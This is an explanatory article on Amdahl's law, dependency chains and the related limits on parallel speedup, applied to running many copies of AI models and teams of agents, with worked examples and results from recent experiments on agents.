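# Amdahl's law, contention and coherency: the limits on speeding up work by adding workers, and what they mean for many copies of an AI

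## What speedup measures, and why it matters for many copies of an AI

Speedup is how many times faster a group of workers finishes a job than one worker would alone. Computer scientists developed the idea for machines with many processors, where a hundred processors rarely finish a program in a hundredth of the time. It also applies to artificial intelligence, because a company can run the same model many times at once. Each running process of the model, with its own text to work from, is called an *instance* or *copy*. On some jobs, a thousand instances that share a goal get through nearly a thousand times the work of one. On others, the thousandth instance, or even the tenth, adds almost nothing. The difference depends largely on how the work can be divided.

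Speedup matters for AI because models are easy to copy. Training a human expert takes decades and yields one expert, whereas the owner of a trained AI model can run as many copies as the hardware allows. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that most people focus on how clever a single AI will be and overlook what AIs gain collectively from copying and merging, though he is only 25% sure of the scenario he goes on to describe. Forecasts often start by counting copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a future model whose owner could run millions of instances on the hardware that trained it. He expects the copies to work alone on unrelated tasks or together "in the same way humans would collaborate". *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, a 2025 report from the research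 group Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, reckoned that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. These figures count copies, and the number of copies does not by itself determine how much work gets done.

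### Speedup and efficiency

A *worker*, in what follows, is anything that does a share of a job: a processor, a person or an AI instance. N stands for the number of workers. Speedup compares two times:

S(N) = (time one worker needs for a job) / (time N workers need for the same job)

*Efficiency* is the speedup per worker:

efficiency = S(N) / N

Suppose one lawyer needs 40 hours to check a stack of contracts, and five lawyers who share the stack need 10. The speedup is 40/10, or 4, and the efficiency is 4/5, or 80%. The five lawyers work 50 hours in total, 10 more than one lawyer would. In the university lecture slides *Introduction to Parallel & Distributed Programming*, Subodh Kumar calls the 50 hours the *cost* of doing the job in parallel and the extra 10 its *overhead*.

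A large speedup can come with very low efficiency, as Kumar warns. Suppose one processor needs 1,000 steps for a job and 100 processors need 100 steps. The job finishes in a tenth of the time, but the 100 processors use 10,000 steps between them, ten times what one would use alone, so their efficiency is 10%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the person waiting values the time saved. With AI instances, the overhead adds to the bill, because providers charge for the text that a model reads and writes.

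The definition of speedup also requires the job to be the same and done to the same standard. Processors adding up columns of figures meet this condition easily, but several AI instances working in parallel often produce a better answer, whether or not they finish sooner. Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain, in Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), give three reasons for running instances in parallel: the group solves harder problems more reliably, it saves time, and it ties up less computer memory. Only the time saved is speedup. Finding that ten instances score higher than one on a test is useful, but it doesn't give S(10).

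### One job sooner, or more jobs in the same time

*Throughput* is the amount of work finished per unit of time. For a single worker who does one job at a time, throughput and speedup move together. If each job takes 15 minutes, the worker finishes four an hour. Greenstreet and Mitchell (2018) point out in *Speedup* that this stops being true once work runs in parallel. Several jobs can then be under way at once, so throughput can rise while each job takes as long as before.

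A textbook section, *Limits of Parallelism and Scaling*, illustrates this with a painting business. One painter paints a 20-foot fence in an hour, and four painters can probably do it in 15 minutes. Twenty painters will not do it in three minutes, because they crowd the fence and have to wait for one another. The business does better to send the other sixteen to other fences. The twenty painters can finish five fences in 15 minutes by working in groups of four, or twenty fences in an hour with one painter at each.

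Both plans finish twenty fences an hour, so their throughput is equal, but a customer waits 15 minutes under one and an hour under the other. Neither plan helps a customer who has a single fence and wants it finished in three minutes.

In OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematics, each agent appears to have worked mostly on its own problem. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model tackled roughly 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, most of them averaging about three hours of computation at the rate of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Nobody had to divide a proof among instances, and the run on one problem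 didn't depend on the run on another. This is close to the best case for throughput, because with 4,000 instances OpenAI could attempt every problem in the time the longest one takes. But a mathematician waiting for one particular proof would have waited about as long whether the model was working on that problem alone or on all 4,000, and doubling the number of instances would not by itself have produced that proof sooner.

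The 7 million "digital workers" are the same kind of count. Epoch AI divided the amount of text that GPT-5, OpenAI's model at the time, produced in a day by the amount that would match one person's day of work. The result is a throughput, in person-days of work per day. It is not a speedup, so it doesn't imply that 7 million instances could finish a year-long project in a few seconds.

Many jobs fall between the two. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports that instances of its model Claude, working from high-level direction, searched DNA data and found an enzyme system with features reminiscent of CRISPR, the bacterial machinery behind gene editing. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* puts the search at around 950 agents and more than 200,000 sequences, or about 210 sequences per agent. Most of the job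 split up almost as easily as a street full of fences, since an agent can examine one sequence without having seen the rest. Researchers then checked the finding with laboratory tests. The time from the first sequence to the confirmed finding includes those tests, and another thousand agents would have done little to shorten them.

### What a copy is, and what it holds

The AI systems in these examples are language models, programs that take in text and continue it. Training sets a large collection of numbers inside the model, and every copy runs on the same numbers, so all copies start with the same abilities and general knowledge.

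Copies of a model come to differ through the *context window*, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes it as a "working memory", separate from the text that the model learned from in training. As work goes on, the window fills with each new message and each of the model's replies until it reaches the limit.

An *agent* is an AI instance that acts with tools. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's definition of agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model writes a request, such as to search the web or run a program. The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the context window. The model then uses the longer text to write its next request, and the loop repeats until the job is finished.

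An *orchestrator* is an agent that hands parts of a job to other agents, its *subagents*. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* describes a search system in which a lead agent analyses the user's question, chooses a strategy and launches several subagents that search at the same time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a subagent works in its own context window and returns only a summary, which keeps search results and file contents out of the main conversation. Ho and Denain at Epoch AI show the benefit with five independent subtasks. An instance that does them in turn starts the fifth with all the text from the first four still in working memory, whereas each of five instances holds only the text from its own subtask.

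Even if two copies share a goal, they still hold different information once they have read different things. Suppose one copy reads the first half of a 200-page file, another reads the second half, and both are told to find the contradiction in it. If page 10 contradicts page 190, neither copy can find the contradiction alone, however able the model is, because neither has both pages.

Claude Code also lets instances work as a team, with one as the lead and the others as teammates, and here the instances differ in what they know from the start. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a new teammate loads the project's standing instructions and a prompt written by the lead, but not the lead's conversation history. If the lead has already settled that the program must run on old phones, a teammate learns this only if the lead includes it in the prompt or a later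 message. The copies can close such gaps by writing notes and reading one another's, but that takes time and puts back into each context window some of the text that splitting the work had kept out. Human teams have the same problem, and their members may also want different things, which copies with a common goal do not.

### Where the time goes

For a team of this kind, Anthropic recommends starting with three to five teammates, and suggests three even for 15 independent tasks. It warns that beyond a certain point, additional teammates don't speed up the work in proportion, and that three focused teammates often outperform five scattered ones. This is practical advice about an experimental feature, not a measurement, but these teams are far smaller than the millions in the forecasts. Part of the gap is due to money, since each teammate adds to the cost. The rest is due to time, which workers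 on a shared job can lose in three ways.

Some steps have to wait for earlier steps. A second coat of paint must wait until the first is dry, and hiring another painter does not make it dry faster. In a Claude Code team, the software prevents teammates from claiming a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. The share of a job that workers cannot split is its *serial fraction*, and Amdahl's law gives the maximum speedup this fraction allows.

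Workers also wait for things that only one of them can use at a time, which is called *contention*. Four cooks in a kitchen with one oven can chop vegetables side by side, but they have to bake in turn. A second oven would shorten the queue because the lasagne doesn't depend on the pie, but it wouldn't help if the lasagne were waiting for its own sauce. Claude Code has a small queue of this kind at the team's task list, which the software locks while a teammate claims a task so that no one else can take the same one.

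Workers also spend time keeping shared information consistent, and this time is called the *coherency cost*. Three siblings are planning a party, and each has a copy of the guest list. If one adds two cousins without telling the others, another may give the caterer the old number. To prevent this, they must call each other after every change, which takes time even if nobody is waiting in a queue. Each change takes two calls among three siblings and nine among ten, and with ten there are more people making changes.

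AI instances that share a plan or a body of code are in the same position as the siblings. A Claude Code agent has to send each teammate a separate message to reach the whole team, and when two teammates edit the same file, one can overwrite the other's changes. Anthropic's remedy is to give each teammate its own set of files, which works as long as the project can be divided into parts that can be changed independently.

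## Amdahl's law: the part of a job that cannot be split

Amdahl's law, which relates speedup to the serial fraction, began as one side of an argument about how to build computers. At a conference in Atlantic City in April 1967, Gene Amdahl, the designer of IBM's System/360 computers, disputed the view that single computers had reached their limits and that large advances could come only from connecting many of them. His opponent was Daniel Slotnick, who championed the ILLIAC IV, which was to have 256 processors carrying out the same instruction at the same time on different data.

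Amdahl (1967) reported that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were "data management housekeeping", a share that had barely changed in ten years. This work seemed to be sequential. Amdahl thought designers might halve its share on a single-purpose machine, but were highly unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Halving it would leave 20% of the job sequential, which limits the speedup to five times, however many processors do the rest. Cutting it by two-thirds would leave about 13%, for a limit of a little over seven. Amdahl therefore put the limit at five to seven times the speed of sequential processing. He added that real physical problems have irregular boundaries and uneven interiors, which would slow a parallel machine by a further factor of roughly three to ten.

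The published paper contains no equation, but according to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a personal tribute* (2015), Amdahl showed the formula on his slides. He estimated that the operating system of a machine like the ILLIAC IV would take 25% to 45% of the processor cycles, so 64 processors would speed up work only two to four times. Three years after the talk, Willis Ware repeated the formula in a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and called it "Amdahl's law". Amdahl's *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* (2013) sets out the original formula and describes the heated discussions that followed the talk.

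Many people thought Amdahl opposed parallel computing, to his chagrin. In later years he supported machines whose processors follow separate instructions and have separate memories, and he told the writer of the HPCwire tribute that he had never meant his argument for them. AI instances, each with its own context window, are more like those machines than like the ILLIAC IV. We therefore can't apply his estimate of 25% to 45% to AI. The formula still applies, because it requires only a job of fixed size and a share of that job that workers cannot split.

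### The formula

Let T be the time one worker needs for the whole job. The serial part takes σT, where σ is the serial fraction, and the rest takes (1 − σ)T. Adding workers does nothing to the serial part. If N workers share the rest evenly and lose no time in doing so, they finish it in (1 − σ)T/N. The whole job then takes

T(N) = σT + (1 − σ)T/N

Speedup is T divided by T(N). T appears in every term, so it cancels:

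S(N) = 1 / (σ + (1 − σ)/N)

As N grows, (1 − σ)/N shrinks towards zero, and the speedup climbs towards 1/σ without ever reaching it. The computer performance analyst Neil Gunther uses an equivalent form, found by multiplying top and bottom by N, in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (2008):

S(N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1))

In this form, the numerator N is the speedup if none of the job were serial, and the denominator is the factor by which the serial part reduces it. Each extra worker adds σ to the denominator. With Amdahl's figures for the ILLIAC IV, N = 64 and σ between 0.25 and 0.45, the formula gives speedups between 3.8 and 2.2, which is the two-fold to four-fold range on his slides.

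| Serial fraction σ | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Ceiling 1/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

In the row for σ = 0.05, ten workers bring the speedup to 6.9. The next 90 add about 10, and the 900 after that add less than 3. Efficiency falls from 69% to 17% and then to 2%. A team reaches half the ceiling with 1/σ − 1 workers, here 19. At that size the parallel and serial parts take equal time, and with more workers the serial part takes up most of the elapsed time.

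For a small team, reducing σ can speed up work more than adding workers. *Limits of Parallelism and Scaling* gives the example of a program that is 80% parallel and has a speedup of 2.5 on four processors. Adding two processors raises the speedup to 3.0, while rewriting the program so that 90% of it is parallel raises it to 3.08 with the original four.

These are best cases, because the formula includes no time for handing out work, queueing or reconciling different versions of a file. It also assumes the job stays the same size, but people with more workers often take on larger jobs, which Gustafson's law covers.

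### Working out σ from a measured speedup

People who run a team rarely know its serial fraction in advance, but they can time the job. The formula, turned upside down, gives 1/S = σ + (1 − σ)/N. Multiplying by N gives N/S = σN + 1 − σ, and collecting the terms in σ gives

σ = (N/S − 1) / (N − 1)

This is the Karp–Flatt measure. In *Measuring parallel processor performance*, Karp and Flatt (1990) tried it out on published results from parallel computers of the time.

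In the earlier example, five lawyers took 10 hours to check a stack of contracts that would have taken one of them 40. Their speedup was 4, so σ = (5/4 − 1)/4, or about 0.06. If σ stays the same as lawyers are added, the speedup cannot exceed 16, and twenty lawyers should be 9.1 times as fast as one, finishing in about 4.4 hours.

Now suppose twenty lawyers try it and need eight hours. Their speedup is 5, and σ is (20/5 − 1)/19, or about 0.16. The contracts are the same, so the unsplittable share can't have grown from 6% to 16%. Something else is taking more time as the team grows, perhaps a queue outside the office of the one partner who answers questions. The main use of σ is that a rise in it reveals this kind of delay. Falling efficiency alone doesn't, because efficiency falls as a team grows even when σ is constant.

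A value of σ calculated from one measurement always fits that measurement exactly, so the fit is no evidence for the law. Testing the law means predicting a speedup that nobody has measured yet, then measuring it. In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) propose a formula for teams of AI agents modelled on Amdahl's, which they describe as a back-of-envelope aid. They say that work in this area mostly derives its parameters from known results and mainly lacks systematic tests of predictions.

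### What AI agents cannot split

When an orchestrator shares a job among subagents, a single agent still has to read and understand the request, decide how to divide the work, combine the results, and check the whole.

Suppose someone asks an agent to add a payments page to a website. Reading the request and the relevant code takes 5 minutes, planning how to divide the work takes 5, joining the pieces takes 5, and testing the finished site takes 5. The other 80 minutes of work is programming that can be split among subagents. One agent doing the same steps would take 100 minutes, four subagents take 40, and a hundred take just under 21. σ is therefore 0.2, and the ceiling on the speedup is 5.

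But an agent working alone would not need to write out a division of labour or join separate pieces. Without those 10 minutes it needs only 90, so the four subagents' speedup is 2.25, not the 2.5 that the formula gives. Strictly speaking, planning and joining are overhead, not part of the one-worker job's serial work. You can't tell overhead from serial work in a measured speedup, and the Karp–Flatt measure counts both in σ.

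How long these steps take depends partly on the orchestrator. It can send off the obvious pieces while still thinking about the rest, and subagents can test their own pieces before handing them in. Someone still has to test the whole site after the last piece arrives, and if the test fails, one agent may well have to make the repair alone. Joining the pieces also tends to take longer with a larger team, because the orchestrator has to read what each subagent sends back. With a hundred subagents, it would probably take more than 5 minutes.

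### A test with teams of up to five agents

The closest test to the one Lin and colleagues asked for appeared three months before their paper. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) fixed the serial fraction of a set of programming jobs, then measured how fast teams of agents finished them.

Each job consisted of twenty small subtasks. In each subtask, an agent wrote one function in its own file, following a detailed specification, with tests to run against it. The jobs were to build a library of mathematical functions, a set of tools for analysing sales data, and a library for drawing graphics. Each job had three versions, which differed only in how many subtasks formed a chain where each step needed the one before: 2 in the highly parallel version, 10 in the mixed version and 16 in the highly serial version. If all the subtasks take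 equally long, σ is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. Each team had one to five agents, all running the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers ran every combination five times and recorded the elapsed time.

In their Experiment 1, software assigned the subtasks before the start and gave the whole chain to a single agent. The agents had nothing to divide and very little to join, so the experiment isolated the effect of the chain. (In Experiment 2 the agents divided the work among themselves, and the median team was slower than one agent, mainly because of coherency costs.)

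For five agents, the formula gives speedups of 3.57, 1.67 and 1.19 on the three versions. The measured speedups followed the same order, from the largest on the highly parallel jobs to almost none on the highly serial ones, but were lower than the formula allows. On the highly parallel jobs the typical speedup was 2.19, compared with the formula's 1.82 for two agents and 3.57 for five. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, while the researchers could not distinguish Claude Sonnet 4.6's results from the formula's values. The median speedup over all versions, models and team sizes was 1.36.

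Part of the shortfall arose because the agents worked in rounds, and a round ended only when the slowest agent had replied. When assignments were fixed in advance, the slowest reply arrived a median of 2.64 seconds after the average one, and the gap widened as teams grew. Amdahl's formula does not account for these waits because it assumes that the parallel work is split evenly among the workers.

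The paper calls the formula's value a bound, but a well-organised team could have beaten it in this design. The formula applies to a job in which everyone else stands idle during the serial part, and here they did not have to. On a mixed job, one agent could work through the ten-step chain while a second did the ten independent subtasks. Both would finish at about the same time, giving a speedup of 2, compared with the formula's 1.33 for two agents. On a highly parallel job, five agents with four subtasks each could come close to a speedup of 5. The teams therefore fell further short of what was possible than a comparison with the formula suggests. The order of the results supports Amdahl's reasoning well, but the exact ceiling depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the one before.

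The teams also may not all have done the job to the same standard, which a true speedup requires. Agents declared their own subtasks complete, and the software did not check that the tests had passed.

The figures for token use are easier to interpret. *Tokens* are the pieces of text, each about a word long, that models read and write. In the median run of Experiment 1, a team's token use grew by almost the same factor as its speed. But on highly serial jobs, teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and went 1.13 times as fast, so they finished about 12% sooner.

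Much of this waste came from agents with nothing left to do. In every round, each agent received the updated list of subtasks and wrote a reply, even if it had no work, and its record of earlier rounds kept growing. In one run on a mixed job with Gemini 3 Flash, 45% of the replies contributed nothing. One agent wrote "I'll stand by and cheer them on" while a teammate worked on the last subtask.

### Making the serial part faster

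The ceiling of 1/σ applies when all workers are equally fast. The usual response to Amdahl's law is to find a faster worker for the serial part. Amdahl drew this conclusion in 1967, writing that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by very nearly as much.

Amdahl cited figures showing that, at the time, a computer's performance rose with the square of its cost, so twice the hardware in a single system would give four times the performance. But two processors sharing a memory would take 2.2 times the hardware and deliver 1.8 times the performance.

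Forty years later the exchange rate had reversed. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, studied chips that carry many processors, or *cores*. In their model, a designer has a fixed budget of n units of hardware. One unit makes a basic core of speed 1, and r units make a core of speed √r, so doubling a core's speed takes four units and tripling it takes nine. That looks like poor value. But while a program is in its serial part, all the small cores are idle anyway, and a single large core shortens the wait for the whole chip. With one large core and n − r small ones, the speedup is

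S = 1 / (σ/√r + (1 − σ)/(√r + n − r))

The large core runs the serial part alone, at speed √r, then joins the small cores for the rest. The table shows the best speedups for a program that is 99% parallel (σ = 0.01). A version of the analysis appeared in the journal *Computer* in 2008.

| Units of hardware | All basic cores | Equal cores of the best size | One large core, the rest basic |
|---|---|---|---|
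| 64 | 39 | 39 | 49 |
| 256 | 72 | 80 | 166 |
| 1,024 | 91 | 161 | 531 |

With 1,024 units of hardware, the best design by their formula uses about 225 for one core, which runs 15 times as fast as a basic one. That core uses 15 times as much hardware per unit of speed as a basic core, but the chip as a whole is nearly six times as fast as one made only of basic cores.

Hill and Marty's idealised model treats each part of a program as either perfectly serial or perfectly parallel and assumes that scheduling takes no time. It also assumes that someone can build the fast core. In their 2017 *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, they note that gains in single-processor speed began to diminish in the mid-2000s. By 2017, cores were about 20 times slower than if their speed had kept doubling every 18 months since 2003.

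For AI agents, the counterpart of the large core is a strong or fast orchestrator with cheaper subagents. A stronger model may plan and check in fewer steps and with fewer mistakes, and a faster one produces its text sooner. Both cost more per token, but this adds little to the total cost if the orchestrator writes only a small share of the team's text. The subagents wait while the orchestrator plans or checks alone, so a stronger or faster one can shorten that wait.

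Developers can already buy speed for a single instance. In February 2026, Anthropic began offering a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast and cost six times as much, $150 per million output tokens instead of $25 (Willison, 2026). For Opus 4.8, the same speedup cost only twice the normal price, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*, which quotes Anthropic's launch announcement. For Opus 5, eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* lists fast mode at twice the normal input price, with output up to 2.5 times as fast. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens.

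Fast mode speeds up only the model's writing. If an orchestrator spends half of the serial part waiting for tests and other tools, generating text 2.5 times as fast makes the serial part only 1.4 times as fast. Amdahl's law applies here too, with the fraction of time spent waiting in place of σ.

### Ten workers or one worker ten times as fast

Having more workers is equivalent to having faster ones only when a job splits perfectly. Suppose a job would take one ordinary AI instance 100 hours, 10 of them serial, and that splitting it adds no overhead.

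| Who does the job | Serial part (hours) | The rest (hours) | Total (hours) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ordinary worker | 10 | 90 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 ordinary workers | 10 | 9 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 20 ordinary workers | 10 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 ordinary workers | 10 | 0.09 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| 1 worker, 10 times as fast | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 ordinary workers, serial part done 2.5 times as fast | 4 | 9 | 13 | 7.7 |
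| 1,000 ordinary workers, serial part done 2.5 times as fast | 4 | 0.09 | 4.1 | 24.4 |

The single worker who is ten times as fast finishes in 10 hours, nearly twice as fast as ten ordinary workers and slightly faster than a thousand. A worker k times as fast gives a speedup of k whatever the serial fraction, while the speedup from adding ordinary workers can never exceed 1/σ. The fast worker also avoids the planning and joining that the table leaves out. But it has to fit the whole job into one context window, which may be too small for 100 hours of work.

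Adding workers and speeding up the serial part works better than doing either alone. A team of ten that uses a fast mode for the serial part finishes in 13 hours, sooner than a team of twenty without it. If tokens are spread evenly over the 100 hours of work and fast mode costs twice as much per token, using it for the serial part adds 10% to the bill. It saves six hours out of 19 with ten workers, and six out of about ten with a thousand.

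Anthropic does not sell workers ten times as fast, though it does sell extra copies. Ten ordinary instances finish a job sooner than one instance in fast mode, which runs at 2.5 times the normal speed, if the serial fraction is below a third. Above 0.4, no number of ordinary instances can match fast mode, because their maximum speedup, 1/σ, is below 2.5. The highly serial jobs in Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment had a serial fraction of 0.8, and teams working on them used almost six times the tokens to go 13% faster. If fast mode had been available for those models on the terms Anthropic set for Opus 4.8, a single agent could have written its text 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

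## Dependency chains: which thinking has to be done in order

Two jobs can have the same serial fraction and still allow different speedups. Suppose an accountant has to calculate a company's profit in ten one-hour steps, each needing the result of the one before, and write ten letters that take an hour each. If the letters quote the profit, nobody can start them until the calculation ends, so two accountants need 10 + 5 = 15 hours. If the letters are about something else, one accountant can calculate while the other writes, and both finish after 10 hours. Compared with the 20 hours one accountant would need, the speedup is 1.33 in the first case and 2 in the second, but Amdahl's formula, with half the work serial, gives 1.33 for both.

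A *dependency graph* shows the difference, with a dot for each step and an arrow from that step to every step that needs its result. The *total work*, W, is the combined time of all the steps, here 20 hours. The *critical path*, L, is the time the longest chain takes, which is 11 hours if the letters quote the profit (ten steps and one letter) and 10 hours if they don't.

### The shortest and longest time a team should need

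In one hour, N workers do at most N hours of work, so they need at least W/N hours. They also need at least L hours, since nobody can overtake the longest chain. Hence

T(N) ≥ the larger of W/N and L

and the speedup can't exceed either N or W/L. For the accountant with unrelated letters, W/L is 2. Two accountants reach that limit, and a third would have nothing to add.

There is also an upper limit on the time, called the Graham–Brent bound. It holds if no worker ever idles while a step is ready and if handing out steps takes no time:

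T(N) ≤ L + (W − L)/N

To see why, we can split the elapsed time into periods when everyone is busy and periods when someone is idle. Someone is idle only when others are already doing every step that is ready. The longest remaining chain starts with one of those steps, so it gets shorter whenever anyone is idle, and the idle periods total at most L hours. At least one person works during them, so if they last the full L hours, at most W − L hours of work remain for the periods when all N are busy. That work takes at most (W − L)/N hours. If the idle periods are shorter, the limit on the total is lower.

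For two accountants with unrelated letters, the limits are 10 and 15 hours. If both began with the letters, they would finish them in five hours, and then one would have to wait while the other did the calculation. The job would take 15 hours, even though neither accountant idled while a step was ready. The five extra hours would come from leaving the long chain until last.

The upper limit is Amdahl's formula in another form, with L/W as the serial fraction. The speedup that Amdahl's formula gives is therefore a minimum for any team that wastes no time, and the maximum is the smaller of N and W/L. This is why a well-organised team could have beaten the "Amdahl bound" in the experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues, where the subtasks outside the chain were like letters that don't quote the profit. For five agents and subtasks of equal length, the limits are:

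| Version of the job | Subtasks in the chain, out of 20 | Speedup by Amdahl's formula | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 3.57 | 5 |
| Mixed | 10 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

Amdahl's value may still have been a maximum for the way the software divided the work. The software gave the whole chain to one agent and assigned subtasks in rotation. In the mixed run where a teammate stood by and cheered, the agent with the chain had to do subtasks 15 and 20 after finishing the chain, though neither depended on it. If the software divided the ten independent subtasks evenly among five agents, that agent had 12 subtasks, and the team could not finish before it did. The speedup could then be at most 20/12, or 1.67, which is Amdahl's value. If the agent had received only the chain, the limit would have been 2.

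### Chains in agents' work

Real jobs don't come with a dependency graph, so researchers have to reconstruct one from what agents do. Xu, Tian and Jiang (2026), in *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, did this for GAIA, a test with three levels of difficulty that requires searching the web, reading files and running code. They added software to Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs several specialised agents. The software builds a dependency graph during the run and starts each step once the steps it depends on are done.

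| GAIA level | Critical path before (steps) | Critical path after (steps) | Shortened by | Share of steps that can run in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 4.36 | 2.82 | 35% | 24% |
| 2 | 5.71 | 3.29 | 42% | 43% |
| 3 (hardest) | 8.92 | 4.38 | 51% | 64% |

Harder questions have longer chains of dependent steps, but also more work that can run in parallel with the chain. If all steps took equally long, running that work in parallel would allow a speedup of about 1.5 on the easiest questions and 2 on the hardest.

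The measured times fell by less. On Level 2, with one attempt per question, running steps in parallel cut the average time only from 164 to 154 seconds. Some steps can take much longer than others, so halving the number of steps in a chain saves little time if the slowest one remains. On a small version of GAIA2, a successor with longer and less predictable tasks, the time fell from 681 to 244 seconds with almost the same accuracy.

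Xu and colleagues also tried splitting the work more finely. This cut the Level 2 time to 144 seconds, but accuracy with five attempts per question fell from 37% to 25%. They attribute the loss to duplicated work and poorer combining of information. Some of the finer pieces may also have needed results from one another, so the shorter chain may have left out real dependencies. The graphs describe what the agents did, and the agents answered only about one in ten Level 3 questions correctly, so a correct solution may have a longer chain.

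Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) report in *SPORK* that only 15–25% of tool calls on GAIA and on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, can run in parallel with the call before. An agent often needs the result of one call to choose the next, as when it reads one file to find out which file to open next. If a quarter of the calls can run alongside the one before, the calls take three-quarters as many turns, for a speedup of at most 1.33. Xu and colleagues report higher shares, partly because they count calls to the model as well as to tools.

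### One long chain of reasoning or many short ones

A single answer can also contain a chain. Many language models write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. With a fixed budget of tokens, one instance can write one long chain, or several instances can write short ones and take a vote. If the short chains do as well, a company can run more copies instead of having one think for longer.

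*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem on which extra copies are almost useless. The model receives a jumbled list of links that form two separate paths, along with a starting point and two endpoints, and has to say which endpoint is on the same path as the start. The paper represents reasoning as a series of look-ups, each of which shows a point's neighbours. Making 99 look-ups always gives the right answer on paths of length 100, but with 49 or fewer, any method is right exactly half the time. A vote among a thousand instances that each stop at 49 is therefore also right only half the time.

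Their second construction is less extreme. The path has junctions, each with a short and a long way through, so a short chain reaches the end only if it guesses well at most of them. More copies help, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of junctions. The proof relies on the look-up picture, which Mirtaheri and colleagues support only with heuristic arguments, though their experiments agree with it. Both a small model trained for the task and an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters had a range of chain lengths in which a slightly shorter chain needed many more copies to reach the same accuracy.

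Other experiments disagree about which approach is better:

- *Step-by-step execution.* In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), the researchers had a model carry out a long series of steps. Voting among short answers helped slightly, but fell far short of a chain of thought with the same number of tokens.
- *Generating images.* In *UniT* (2026), four successive versions of an image, each refining the last, matched the best of ten independent attempts on one test. The successive versions took 2.5 times fewer images, but somebody with enough hardware could have made the ten attempts at once and finished sooner.
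- *Longer thinking on a fixed budget.* In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), parallel chains were about 22% more accurate than one chain that the researchers extended by telling the model to keep thinking, with 16,000 tokens for each method.
- *Repeated revision.* In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025), the researchers had two reasoning models revise their own answers 40 times. For the same number of tokens, independent attempts were much more likely to include a correct answer.

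The results fit together if what matters is whether the extra steps depend on the earlier ones. In the experiments where long chains did worse, the researchers pushed the models to continue past the point where they would have stopped. The models had probably already done the steps the problem required, and a fresh attempt gave them another chance to avoid a mistake. On the path problem, a chain that stops early has no answer yet, and neither do copies that stop equally early. Copies can therefore replace thinking time only once each copy has enough time to finish the chain. All but one of these experiments date from 2025 and used models much weaker than today's, so they are better evidence about which types of problem need a long chain than about how long a chain a current model needs.

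### Problems that may have no shortcut

A job's critical path depends on the method used, and a better method may have a shorter one. Adding a million numbers one at a time takes a chain of 999,999 additions. If workers instead add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, the longest chain has 20 additions.

Computer scientists study which problems have to be solved in order by asking how the solving time grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, which is the usual definition of "efficiently solvable". The class NC contains the problems that many processors can solve together in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size, where the number of processors may grow as a fixed power of the size itself. Addition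 is in NC. Every problem in NC is also in P, but nobody knows whether every problem in P is in NC.

The most likely exceptions are the *P-complete* problems. These are problems in P that every other problem in P can be translated into using very little memory, so a very fast parallel method for one of them would give a very fast parallel method for all of P. The standard example is the *circuit value problem*, which asks whether a circuit of logic gates outputs true or false for given inputs. Each gate can be evaluated only after the gates that feed it. Most gates in a shallow circuit can be evaluated at once, but nobody has found a general way to evaluate deep circuits quickly.

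P-complete problems can look simple. One example is predicting the state of a cell in a grid after a given number of ticks. Each cell has one of two states, and at each tick it takes the majority state among itself and its four neighbours. In 1997 Cristopher Moore conjectured that a fast parallel method exists for this problem. *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* (Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson, 2026) proves that the grid can imitate any logic circuit made of AND and OR gates, so such a method exists only if NC equals P.

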